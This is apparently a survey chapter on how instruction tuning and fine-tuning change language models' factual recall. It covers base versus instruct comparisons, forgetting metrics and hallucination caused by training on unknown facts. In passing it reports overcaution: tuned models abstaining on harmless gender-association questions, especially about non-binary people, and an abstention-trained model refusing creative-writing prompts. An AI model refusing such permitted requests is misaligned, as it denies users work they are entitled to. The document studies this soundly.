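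To find where the deficits for race and religion came from, Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran Llama 3.1 8B in three conditions. First, they gave the base weights a prompt that looked like a database of survey records, with two solved examples about weather forecasts and commuting. Next, they gave the instruct weights the same prompt. Then they gave the instruct weights the task in their chat layout. The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of tuning the weights, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the format. They repeated the comparison of base and instruct weights on Mistral 7B, but with only two survey waves.

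| Model and trait | $\Delta$ in base model | Change from tuned weights | Change from chat layout | Smallest change in weights the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, race | −10.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, religion | −5.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B, race | −7.3 | −1.2 | not tested | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B, religion | −3.6 | +1.9 | not tested | 5.3 |

Nearly all of the deficit was already present in the base models. Safety training therefore cannot be the main reason Llama tended to omit race and religion on this task, although someone who had tested only the instruct version might well have concluded that it was.

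The estimates do not rule out smaller effects. For race in Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the change from tuning runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so tuning may have increased or reduced the deficit by a few points. The Mistral result for religion is even weaker, because the test could reliably detect only changes larger than the deficit. As in Staufer's comparison, supervised fine-tuning and preference training could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

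The prompt seems to have worked for the base model. All of the Llama base model's completions had a usable format, and its answers varied between demographic groups even more than those of real respondents. So the deficit did not arise because the base model ignored the profiles altogether.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos call the pattern "sensitive-dimension suppression" and attribute it to norms in the training text. Much of it could arise without the models avoiding sensitive topics. The models kept a given trait in roughly 43–53% of pairs, whether it was the more important trait in 22% of real cases or in 78%. A model that chooses almost at random will keep the most important traits too rarely, and in this survey those were race and religion. GPT-4o-mini also dropped "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" about 19 to 22 points too often but kept "White" 16 points too often, whereas a model that avoided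 race as a subject should have dropped "White" as well.

Random choice cannot explain everything, however. One comparison used no survey answers and looked only at which single trait's effect the combined profile resembled. Race was the better match in 39% of its contests and religion in 35%, against 63% for age, so something else does make race and religion weak in combination.

None of this work tests what models know about real people. A model may ignore the word "Black" in a simulated profile and still know that a particular senator is Black. The three-condition comparison also includes no figure for gender, so it cannot explain the fall in WikiMem. It does provide a design that would explain the fall, and one clear case in which an apparent effect of safety training arose before that training.

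### Models that decline to answer about gender

Post-training seems to make models decline to answer some questions about gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, to discourage direct comparison. More than half of the features were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others.

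Wan and colleagues put the same questions to 16 language models, including base and instruct versions of the same open models. They counted a reply as an abstention if the model objected to the question, for example by stating that physical attributes have nothing to do with gender identity. Some of these replies still included a rating, usually the minimum of 1. Almost all abstentions came from Gemini 3 Flash and the open instruct models. The base versions of those open models rarely or never abstained.

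Some of that difference may come from conversational style. A base model asked for a number tends to continue with something that looks like a number, and it has had less training in raising objections. But style cannot explain why the tuned models abstained far more often on questions about non-binary people than on otherwise identical questions about women or men. Wan and colleagues think post-training may have made these models oversensitive to prompts that mention non-binary people.

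The models may instead have declined to answer because the question has no settled answer, since the human raters also agreed least about non-binary people. One typical reply was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, like anyone else. This is a reasonable objection, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from a learned safety behaviour. Post-training does not always lead to abstention, since the other proprietary models in the study had also gone through it and rarely abstained.

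When the models did give ratings, tuning changed the numbers more than the underlying associations. The instruct versions' ratings were generally closer to the human averages than the base versions' were, but the instruct versions were not consistently better at ranking the features from least to most associated with a gender.

These results make it plausible that models are trained to abstain from questions about gender, but they do not explain the WikiMem result. The questions concern shared associations with descriptions rather than the gender of any named person. The abstentions are also concentrated in a category that Wikidata applies to very few people. Finally, an abstention in a generated reply would not change WikiMem's ranking unless the same training also changed the relative odds of the two labels.

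### Stated policies and demonstrated causes

Developers have reasons to discourage models from stating people's gender. According to Wan and colleagues, researchers in AI fairness and accessibility recommend that when a system cannot confirm the identity of someone it describes, it should mention visible features such as short hair and avoid labels such as "she". Wan and colleagues report that recent models increasingly do this by default. If companies share this norm, that could explain why the same pattern appears in several model families.

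The recommendation fits WikiMem's cases poorly, though, because it concerns guesses about strangers, typically in photographs, while Staufer used people whose sex or gender is on public record. A rule against revealing private data would also fit poorly, because the gender of a well-known actor or politician is rarely private.

Even a published rule that explicitly mentioned gender would show only what a developer wanted the model to do, not that training on the rule caused a particular score to fall. The cause is also unclear in the later audit, where Ministral 8B Instruct gave almost no confident answers about invented people. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign of explicit safety gating, but a model that had only learned to recognise unfamiliar names could behave the same way.

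Scoring the same facts at every checkpoint, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to preference training, would come much closer to an answer. Olmo 3's public checkpoints would suit this. The experiment would need to merge repeated labels, report $L(h)$ with and without the similar-name correction, and use both plain sentences and the chat layout. It should also sample ordinary answers and count the refusals. The explanations then predict different results:

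| Explanation | Odds of true against false label, without name correction | Sampled answers in chat | Effect of changing the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Little change | Refusals increase at one stage | Refusals mostly in the chat layout |
| Shift away from protected attributes | May hold steady while the probability of every gender label falls | Gender appears less often, even without refusals | Little effect |
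| Changed response to format | Fall for plain sentences | Correct answers continue | Score recovers in the chat layout |
| Artefact of the measure | Remain high at every stage | Correct answers continue | Little effect |

If the score for gender first fell during supervised fine-tuning, that would suggest the example answers caused it, whereas a fall that began during preference training would suggest the comparisons did. To identify which examples were responsible, researchers would still have to repeat that stage without the training examples that concern sensitive attributes and see whether the score fell anyway.

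## Base models that recall more than their instruction-tuned versions

Base models often do better than their instruction-tuned versions on tests that require a written answer. The WikiMem test, in which instruction tuning raised the scores for most personal facts, did not require one. Khalil and Mourad found one of the largest differences while preparing an entry for a 2026 competition in which a language model fills in missing parts of a database from memory. The model receives a subject and a relation, such as a lake and its area or a company and the stock exchanges that list it, and must supply every correct value. The rules allowed only open models of up to 32 billion parameters and prohibited fine-tuning and looking things up.

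### A probe of areas

To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad ran a quick test on 100 questions about the areas of lakes and other places. They asked for each area in several wordings, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and sampled 8 to 12 answers. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

The "voted" score is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer is correct. The "ceiling" score is the share for which the correct answer appears at least once, which makes it a form of pass@k. Four of the model families tested had both a published base version and a published instruct version. The base models received the questions only as text to complete, while the instruct models received them both as the same text and in chat.

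| Model | Base, voted | Instruct in chat, voted | Instruct with the base model's prompt, voted | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In chat, Gemma 3 27B lost 0.29 and the smaller Gemma 3 model lost 0.35, while Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo lost only 0.08. Size does not explain the difference, because Gemma 2 27B is as large as Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 27B base model recalled more areas than the Gemma 2 27B base model, but its instruct version gave fewer correct answers than Gemma 2 27B's. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss depends on how each model was tuned.

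With only 100 questions, the smaller losses could be due to chance. Assuming the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of six or seven points, so an eight-point gap is weak evidence of a loss. The 29-point gap for Gemma 3 27B is nearly five standard errors.

### The full system

For the competition, Khalil and Mourad showed the base model several completed lines, such as one giving the area of Lake Victoria, followed by an unfinished line about the subject of the question. They drew 64 to 256 samples per question. For areas and seating capacities, they took the middle value of the largest cluster of similar figures. For the other relations, they kept answers that recurred often enough and left the entry empty if none did.

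With this system, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 on the official test, which penalises both missing and surplus answers. The instruct version scored 0.568 in chat, despite using a more elaborate procedure with solved examples and a yes-or-no check of each candidate answer. The base model's advantage was largest for areas (0.820 against 0.617) and seating capacities (0.316 against 0.160). The two versions scored almost the same on which countries share a land border (0.958 against 0.946).

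These two scores come from different procedures as well as different weights, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the instruct weights through the base model's procedure. Under that procedure, Gemma 3 27B's instruct weights scored 0.085 lower than its base weights. By this estimate, the weights account for about three quarters of the 0.116 gap and the procedure for the rest. The instruct weights also scored 0.085 lower for Gemma 3 12B and 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo, with no difference for Gemma 2 27B. The eight-point losses in the probe therefore shrank to little or nothing on a larger set of questions.

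The overall score also depends partly on whether a model leaves an entry empty when there is no answer. About 40% of the place-of-death questions concern people who are still alive, and a model earns full marks on these by giving no place. A model that guesses too readily would lose points there even if it had lost no facts. But this cannot explain the largest gaps, which are on areas and capacities, because those questions always have an answer.

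### Whether the tuned model "forgot"

Khalil and Mourad take the probe's results as a sign that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Their main evidence is the fall in the ceiling, but a dozen samples cannot distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it has become unlikely to produce.

A fairly small drop in the probability of a correct answer could produce the reported result. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question has the same chance of a correct answer in each sample. With 12 samples, a drop in that chance from 22% to 9% would lower the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.69, even though the model would still produce every fact given enough attempts.

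Less varied answers would also lower the ceiling, because twelve near-identical samples are less likely to include the right figure than twelve different ones. But that alone would not lower the voted score much, because the most probable answer would stay the same. The 29-point fall in the voted score suggests that a wrong figure became more common than the right one on many questions, unless a large share of the tuned model's replies contained no usable figure.

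It is also unclear which prompt produced the lower ceiling. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* describes the instruct ceilings as chat results in the table's caption, but treats them in the text as results from the shared completion prompt. If the caption is right, the fall from 0.95 to 0.69 reflects a change of prompt as well as weights.

The choice of wording also makes the scores somewhat unreliable. For each model version, Khalil and Mourad reported only the score from the best wording, which they picked using the same 100 questions. They acknowledge that this makes the scores a little too high, especially for models whose results vary widely between wordings. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% with each of five wordings. Luck would raise its best score by about five points if the five results were independent, and by less in practice because the wordings share the same questions.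 That could account for much of an eight-point gap, but it is far too little to explain the Gemma 3 gap.

The results with the shared prompt show that the chat layout did not cause the loss. The instruct version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.59 in the layout its developers tuned it for and 0.58 with the plain text that suits a base model. A format mismatch could explain the loss only if it lowered both scores about equally, which is unlikely. Tuning changed the weights so that the model is less likely to produce the right figure in either format.

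Those figures may still be recoverable, since reinforcement learning on factual questions has brought latent facts back into use in other models. Ranking each true area against false ones, as WikiMem does for personal facts, would help to show whether they are. If the true figure still ranked well in the instruct version, it would be wrong to say that the model had forgotten it.

The loss also does not extend to all of Gemma 3 27B's knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about population statistics, compares the base and instruct versions of six models, including Gemma 3 27B. The instruct version did at least as well overall in every pair, although tuning lowered the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek scores on some tasks. On a number of tasks, tuning raised a score from zero. Some base models may have scored zero because they could not follow the task, so the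 comparison may understate the base models' knowledge.

### Following single questions through post-training

An average score cannot show whether a model has kept the same facts or lost some and gained others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracked individual questions from about 100 sub-benchmarks across nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of further training.

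They define "forgetting" as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before the training but incorrectly afterwards, and "backward transfer" as the share it answers incorrectly before but correctly afterwards. The ten invented questions below show how both can occur while the average stays the same.

| Question | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Four capital cities | right | right |
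| 5. The year of a treaty | right | wrong |
| 6. The source of a river | right | wrong |
| 7. A percentage | wrong | right |
| 8. A simple equation | wrong | right |
| 9–10. Two obscure birthplaces | wrong | wrong |

Both models answer six out of ten questions correctly, so an ordinary benchmark would show no change. But the instruct model misses two facts that the base model recalled (20% forgetting) and solves two mathematics problems that the base model got wrong (20% backward transfer).

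Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of these changes will be luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options. There should then be one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers, which makes the share of lucky guesses $(1-a)/(k-1)$ at accuracy $a$. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

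$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\Big(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\;0\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the raw forgetting, and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. The same correction is subtracted from backward transfer. If the ten questions above had four options each, the correction would be $(0.4/3)\times 0.4$, or about 5 percentage points, and forgetting and backward transfer would both fall from 20% to about 15%.

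The correction is too small under its own assumptions. Questions the model had to guess before training are harder for it than average, so it will get them wrong next time more often than its overall error rate. If it still does not know the answers and guesses again among four options, it will be wrong 75% of the time. In the example, guessing alone would then turn $(0.4/3)\times 0.75$, or 10%, of the questions from right to wrong, about twice the amount subtracted.

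The leftover noise seems modest. Intellect-2, a reasoning model that Harmon and colleagues think barely changed from its starting point, had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. The overall pattern also held when they counted only questions with the same result in two runs before training and two runs after it. Differences of one or two points in their results mean little, but many of the differences between subjects are much larger.

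### Losses in knowledge and gains in mathematics

Harmon and colleagues (2025) described forgetting from instruction tuning as "low-to-moderate" in the first preprint of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. The conference's online abstract uses "minimal forgetting", but the final paper returns to "low-to-moderate". The figures given here come from the final paper, which defines moderate forgetting as 10–20% and low forgetting as anything less.

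For three of the general-purpose models, the corrected percentages after instruction tuning were:

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, forgetting / backward transfer | Qwen2.5 7B, forgetting / backward transfer | Qwen2.5 32B, forgetting / backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
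| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 4.6 / 9.0 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 / 19.3 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| All categories | 10.8 / 11.4 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

All three models had net losses in culture and knowledge and net gains in logic and mathematics. These changes nearly cancel out in the totals. Across all categories, Llama's forgetting and backward transfer differ by less than one point, although the model lost a quarter of the culture questions.

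Larger models generally forgot less, but not in the knowledge category. There, forgetting was 6.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 23.4% for the 14-billion version. The smallest model had a net gain in knowledge, with 13.3% backward transfer.

These two categories are poor measures of factual recall, however, because a model could score lower on them without recalling fewer facts. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general trivia and global facts, but also an object-counting test and a reading-comprehension test that supplies the text.

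The liberal arts category, which covers subjects such as history, geography and law, is probably closer to a test of recall. The losses and gains in this category nearly cancel out for the two Qwen models, and Llama gains slightly more than it loses. This result is much milder than the one for culture. It also differs from what Khalil and Mourad found for areas, but their test requires a model to produce an exact figure, whereas a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options.

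Harmon and colleagues also prompted the models differently. They gave the base models solved examples to teach them the format, while the instruct models received written instructions and had to reason step by step. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that supplies most of the tests in the mathematics category, the base models' examples contained no reasoning. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from letting only the instruct models work through the problems in writing.

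A model can also appear to forget because of how it formats its answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others replied with a number when the test required an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues checked for this by having another language model extract the answers. This shrank some of the most extreme results, but the trends remained. They caution that forgetting, as they define it, may mean only that the model no longer produces something it still knows, and that backward transfer often reflects better access to old knowledge.

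Different training can make the same base model forget different amounts. Llama 3.1 Instruct forgot 20.6% of the knowledge questions, whereas a version trained from the same base on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 forgot 11.7%. The reasoning version forgot slightly more on culture (29.0% against 25.3%) but gained far more in mathematics. In a wider comparison of reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models trained only on a narrow domain such as code or mathematics tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. This suggests that the training data matters more than the algorithm, although the models also differed in other ways.

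### Two earlier benchmarks

The first large comparisons had also given conflicting results on whether tuning helps. For *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled 20,713 questions about whether a claim is true, mostly from existing fact-checking datasets. Models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". Models without instruction tuning scored 16.0% lower than tuned ones, averaged over four kinds of prompt, and Hu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF improve factual accuracy.

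Much of that difference came from models that did not answer in the required form. Without solved examples to follow, the base model OPT often repeated the question or produced nothing. Its overall accuracy of 18.8% is about what it would be if the two settings without examples were scored as zero. Another base model, BLOOM, scored 6.6% when the examples included reasoning, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels at random.

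The comparison is closer for Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, which are both tuned versions of LLaMA 7B. When Hu and colleagues gave all three models solved examples without reasoning, LLaMA scored 36.8%, Alpaca 37.9% and Vicuna 35.5%. Based on the dataset's label counts, a model that always answered "No" would have scored 41.4%, so these results are weak evidence of any of the three models' factual knowledge. Vicuna outscored LLaMA only when the examples included reasoning, by 48.5% to 35.3%. In that setting, the untuned models' answers tended to stray into related matters and away from the label.

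In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) concluded that instruction tuning hurts recall. They tested 31 models on 2,000 hand-checked questions from FACT-BENCH, a benchmark they built from Wikidata facts that also appear in Wikipedia articles. A language model turned the facts into questions with short answers, such as the city and state where a particular person was born.

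Yuan and colleagues' results depend on the prompt and the scoring rule. "Exact match" requires the reply to equal the reference answer or an accepted alternative, after standard clean-up. "Contains" requires only that the answer appear somewhere in the reply. They added this looser rule because base models prompted without examples tend to give long replies that exact match marks as wrong.

| Base / tuned model | Ten examples, exact match | No examples, contains |
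|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B / Vicuna 33B | 48.9% / 44.0% | 46.6% / 44.2% |
| Falcon 40B / Falcon 40B Instruct | 42.3% / 40.0% | 30.9% / 40.3% |
| Falcon 180B / Falcon 180B Chat | 53.5% / 49.3% | 47.5% / 47.1% |
| MPT 30B / MPT 30B Instruct | 36.1% / 31.5% | 35.0% / 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B / Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.8% / 27.2% | 29.3% / 29.3% |
| UL2 20B / FLAN-UL2 20B | 23.5% / 23.9% | 23.6% / 25.2% |

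With ten examples, the base model usually scored two to five points higher, but Yuan and colleagues overstate this advantage by calling it consistent. FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than its base model both with and without examples, and Falcon 40B Instruct scored more than nine points higher than its base model without them. The "contains" rule also tends to favour long replies, because a model that names several places has more chances to include the right one.

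Worse recall probably doesn't fully explain Mistral's large loss. Ten examples raised the base model's exact-match score by about 12 points, but the instruct model's by only about one. Yuan and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompts, and the instruct version may have been worse at learning from examples in that format. Without examples, the two versions were level under the "contains" rule.

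The smaller losses in the LLaMA, Falcon and MPT families are harder to attribute to format alone, because the examples showed every model how to answer. Yuan and colleagues present the result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly changes the style of answers, and also suggest that an alignment tax causes the drop. The two explanations are compatible if tuning makes facts harder to bring out without removing them. FACT-BENCH cannot test this, because it scores only one greedy answer per question.

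## Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The content of the fine-tuning data may be one cause of lost recall. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that training on such answers teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods as facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They found that training on unknown facts damages the model's existing knowledge, but mostly when training continues long enough for the model to memorise those facts.

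### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues made short questions from Wikidata facts, such as where someone was born or who someone married. To find out which ones the model could already answer, they asked each question after ten different sets of four solved examples. They took the greedy answer and 16 random samples for each set, and used the results to sort the facts into four categories.

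| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | correct at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 36% |

WeaklyKnown facts are latent facts, though the model may have guessed some of them by chance, given 160 samples per question. The Unknown label seems reliable, because none of the fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions.

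Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown ones. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact but shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

It learned the answers to known questions much faster. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen. The effect is clearest in models trained on a single category:

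| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts, the model missed nearly half of the questions that the base model had answered correctly every time. Stopping early prevented almost all of this damage. In mixed datasets, removing the Unknown questions made almost no difference to a model stopped early, so these questions did little harm until the model learned them.

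A linear regression summarises the mixed runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of questions of that type that the model has learned to answer. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. This matches the fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs, although the regression used data from those same runs. After the model learned unfamiliar facts, such as where places are, its accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. The coefficient for these was smaller, at −3.0.

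Training on MaybeKnown questions worked best. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, from 60.1% with HighlyKnown training, and barely reduced accuracy on the other test questions. Gekhman and colleagues see this as a limit on the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the choice of training facts affected how well the model used its existing knowledge, as well as the style of its answers.

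### Shorter training and real instruction data

Early stopping may protect less in practice, because a developer who trains on many tasks at once has to choose one stopping point for all of them. Unknown facts can also do damage within a few epochs. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found severe losses after only three epochs.

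In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them in extra pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and kept the other 1,000 for testing. When they replaced every training question about one attribute with questions about people the model had never seen, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half.

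The damage was much milder when some questions about the same attribute were about known people. Without such questions, even a small number of unknown facts caused severe damage. The total share of unknown facts in a dataset may therefore matter less than whether they make up all the examples of one type.

Dang and colleagues also found a way to undo most of the damage. They trained a model on unknown facts, then on a final batch of questions about people it already knew. When this batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same questions into the rest of the data helped less. The final batch never mentioned the people in the test, so the model could not have relearned their details from it, and many of the lost answers must still have been in the weights.

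Real instruction data contains long answers that mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers to 3,468 prompts into separate claims, then asked the base model several questions about each claim. By this test, Qwen3 4B already knew roughly 79% of the factual claims.

They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, keeping only known claims, equal numbers of known and unknown claims, or only unknown claims. When the models wrote biographies of 500 people, a fact-checking system found support for 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims, respectively. Nearly all of the drop had occurred when half the training claims were unknown, unlike in the regression for PaLM 2-S.

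The first model had an advantage partly because it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others. It also made fewer supported claims in total than either. All three had trained on the same number of refusals (302), but the other two had also been trained to state facts they did not know.

### Why learning new facts causes errors

The usual explanation is that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to answer without support. Training on an Unknown question rewards the model for a specific answer that its weights do not favour, and the model may generalise by producing plausible answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues favour this account because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of fact. Becker and colleagues' results also fit it, since the 302 refusals had little effect when the other training answers contradicted them.

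A model's loss of facts it already knew is harder to explain by a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this loss in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In their main run, on Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

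To find the cause, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every fact. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas learning facts about places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. If the only problem were unsupported answers, or if the model had run out of capacity, the random identifiers should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

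Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose subjects have similar internal representations. They model the network's memory as a matrix $W$ that links a vector $k_x$ for each subject to a vector $u_y$ for each answer, so that answer $y$ gets the score $u_y^{\top}Wk_x$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

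$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. An identifier gives the same push multiplied by a smaller number. The model forgets where Milan is once "Greece" overtakes "Italy", so facts with a narrow lead over their competitors are the most vulnerable.

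The experiment supports this. Kaplan and colleagues made four sets of 10,000 names whose average similarity to real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. Training on them lowered performance by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

This does not rule out a learned habit of guessing. A question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks so unlike an ordinary question that a habit learned there might not carry over to questions about real places such as Milan. The test also used only facts that the model knew, so it could not show whether the model had become more likely to guess about facts it did not know. Interference could damage known facts while the habit affects what the model does when it has no answer.

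Dang and colleagues found that after learning unknown facts, their model paid less attention to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar finding by Ghosal and colleagues, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model give generic but plausible answers even when it has the relevant knowledge. In Dang and colleagues' tests, errors also spread more to tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, where performance dropped by 16.6%, than to tasks with the same meaning in different words, where it dropped by 6.7%.

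### Training a model to abstain

If unsupported answers in the training data encourage guessing, one remedy is to replace them with an admission of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and changed every Unknown answer to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The shares of all questions follow by multiplication:

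| Answers to Unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

For every hundred questions, the remedy removed nearly 35 wrong answers but also 6.7 correct ones, about one in six of the correct answers the model would otherwise have given. A user would benefit overall if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. But the more cautious model scores 6.7 points lower on a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer.

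Relabelling also made long training less harmful. Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% after 50 epochs, although the model answered slightly fewer questions.

The drawback is larger in long answers. Becker and colleagues removed claims the model did not know from their training answers, and replaced an answer with a refusal when too little of it remained. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 and refusals rose from 4 to 252. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had made false claims, so the model was mostly refusing because it lacked knowledge, not because of a policy about discussing people. It was also too cautious in a test of instruction following, where it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

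### When fine-tuning teaches usable facts

Fine-tuning can put new facts into a model. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned to answer about 95% of its previously unknown training questions, but this shows only that it could answer questions it had been trained on. A more useful result would be a model that can answer new questions about a document it was trained on.

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 and Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The model had to learn 256 new articles and answer questions about them. The researchers used another 1,720 film articles, with their own questions, as practice material.

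| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Practice questions alone, then with their articles, then new articles | 48.1% | not reported |

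The third row shows the standard recipe, in which the 7B model trained on the articles until it could predict nearly every token with certainty. It still answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, while the original model answered 72.2% when given the article to read. Memorising a text is evidently not enough for a model to recall its facts when asked.

Jiang and colleagues argue that practising first helps because a model stores facts more accessibly once it has learned how questions are used to retrieve them. Repeating the new articles during the question stage left the standard recipe's score at 30.2%, so forgetting during that stage does not explain the recipe's weakness. Order mattered within the practice material too. When the repeats of each item came together, the score was 38.2% with questions before their article, compared with 27.2% with questions after it. Practice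 on subjects other than film also helped, raising the 7B model's score from 23.6% under the standard recipe to 36.9%.

Mixing statements with questions can work for a similar reason. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies and questions about half the people. It correctly answered 88.6% of questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% for a model trained on the biographies first and then the questions.

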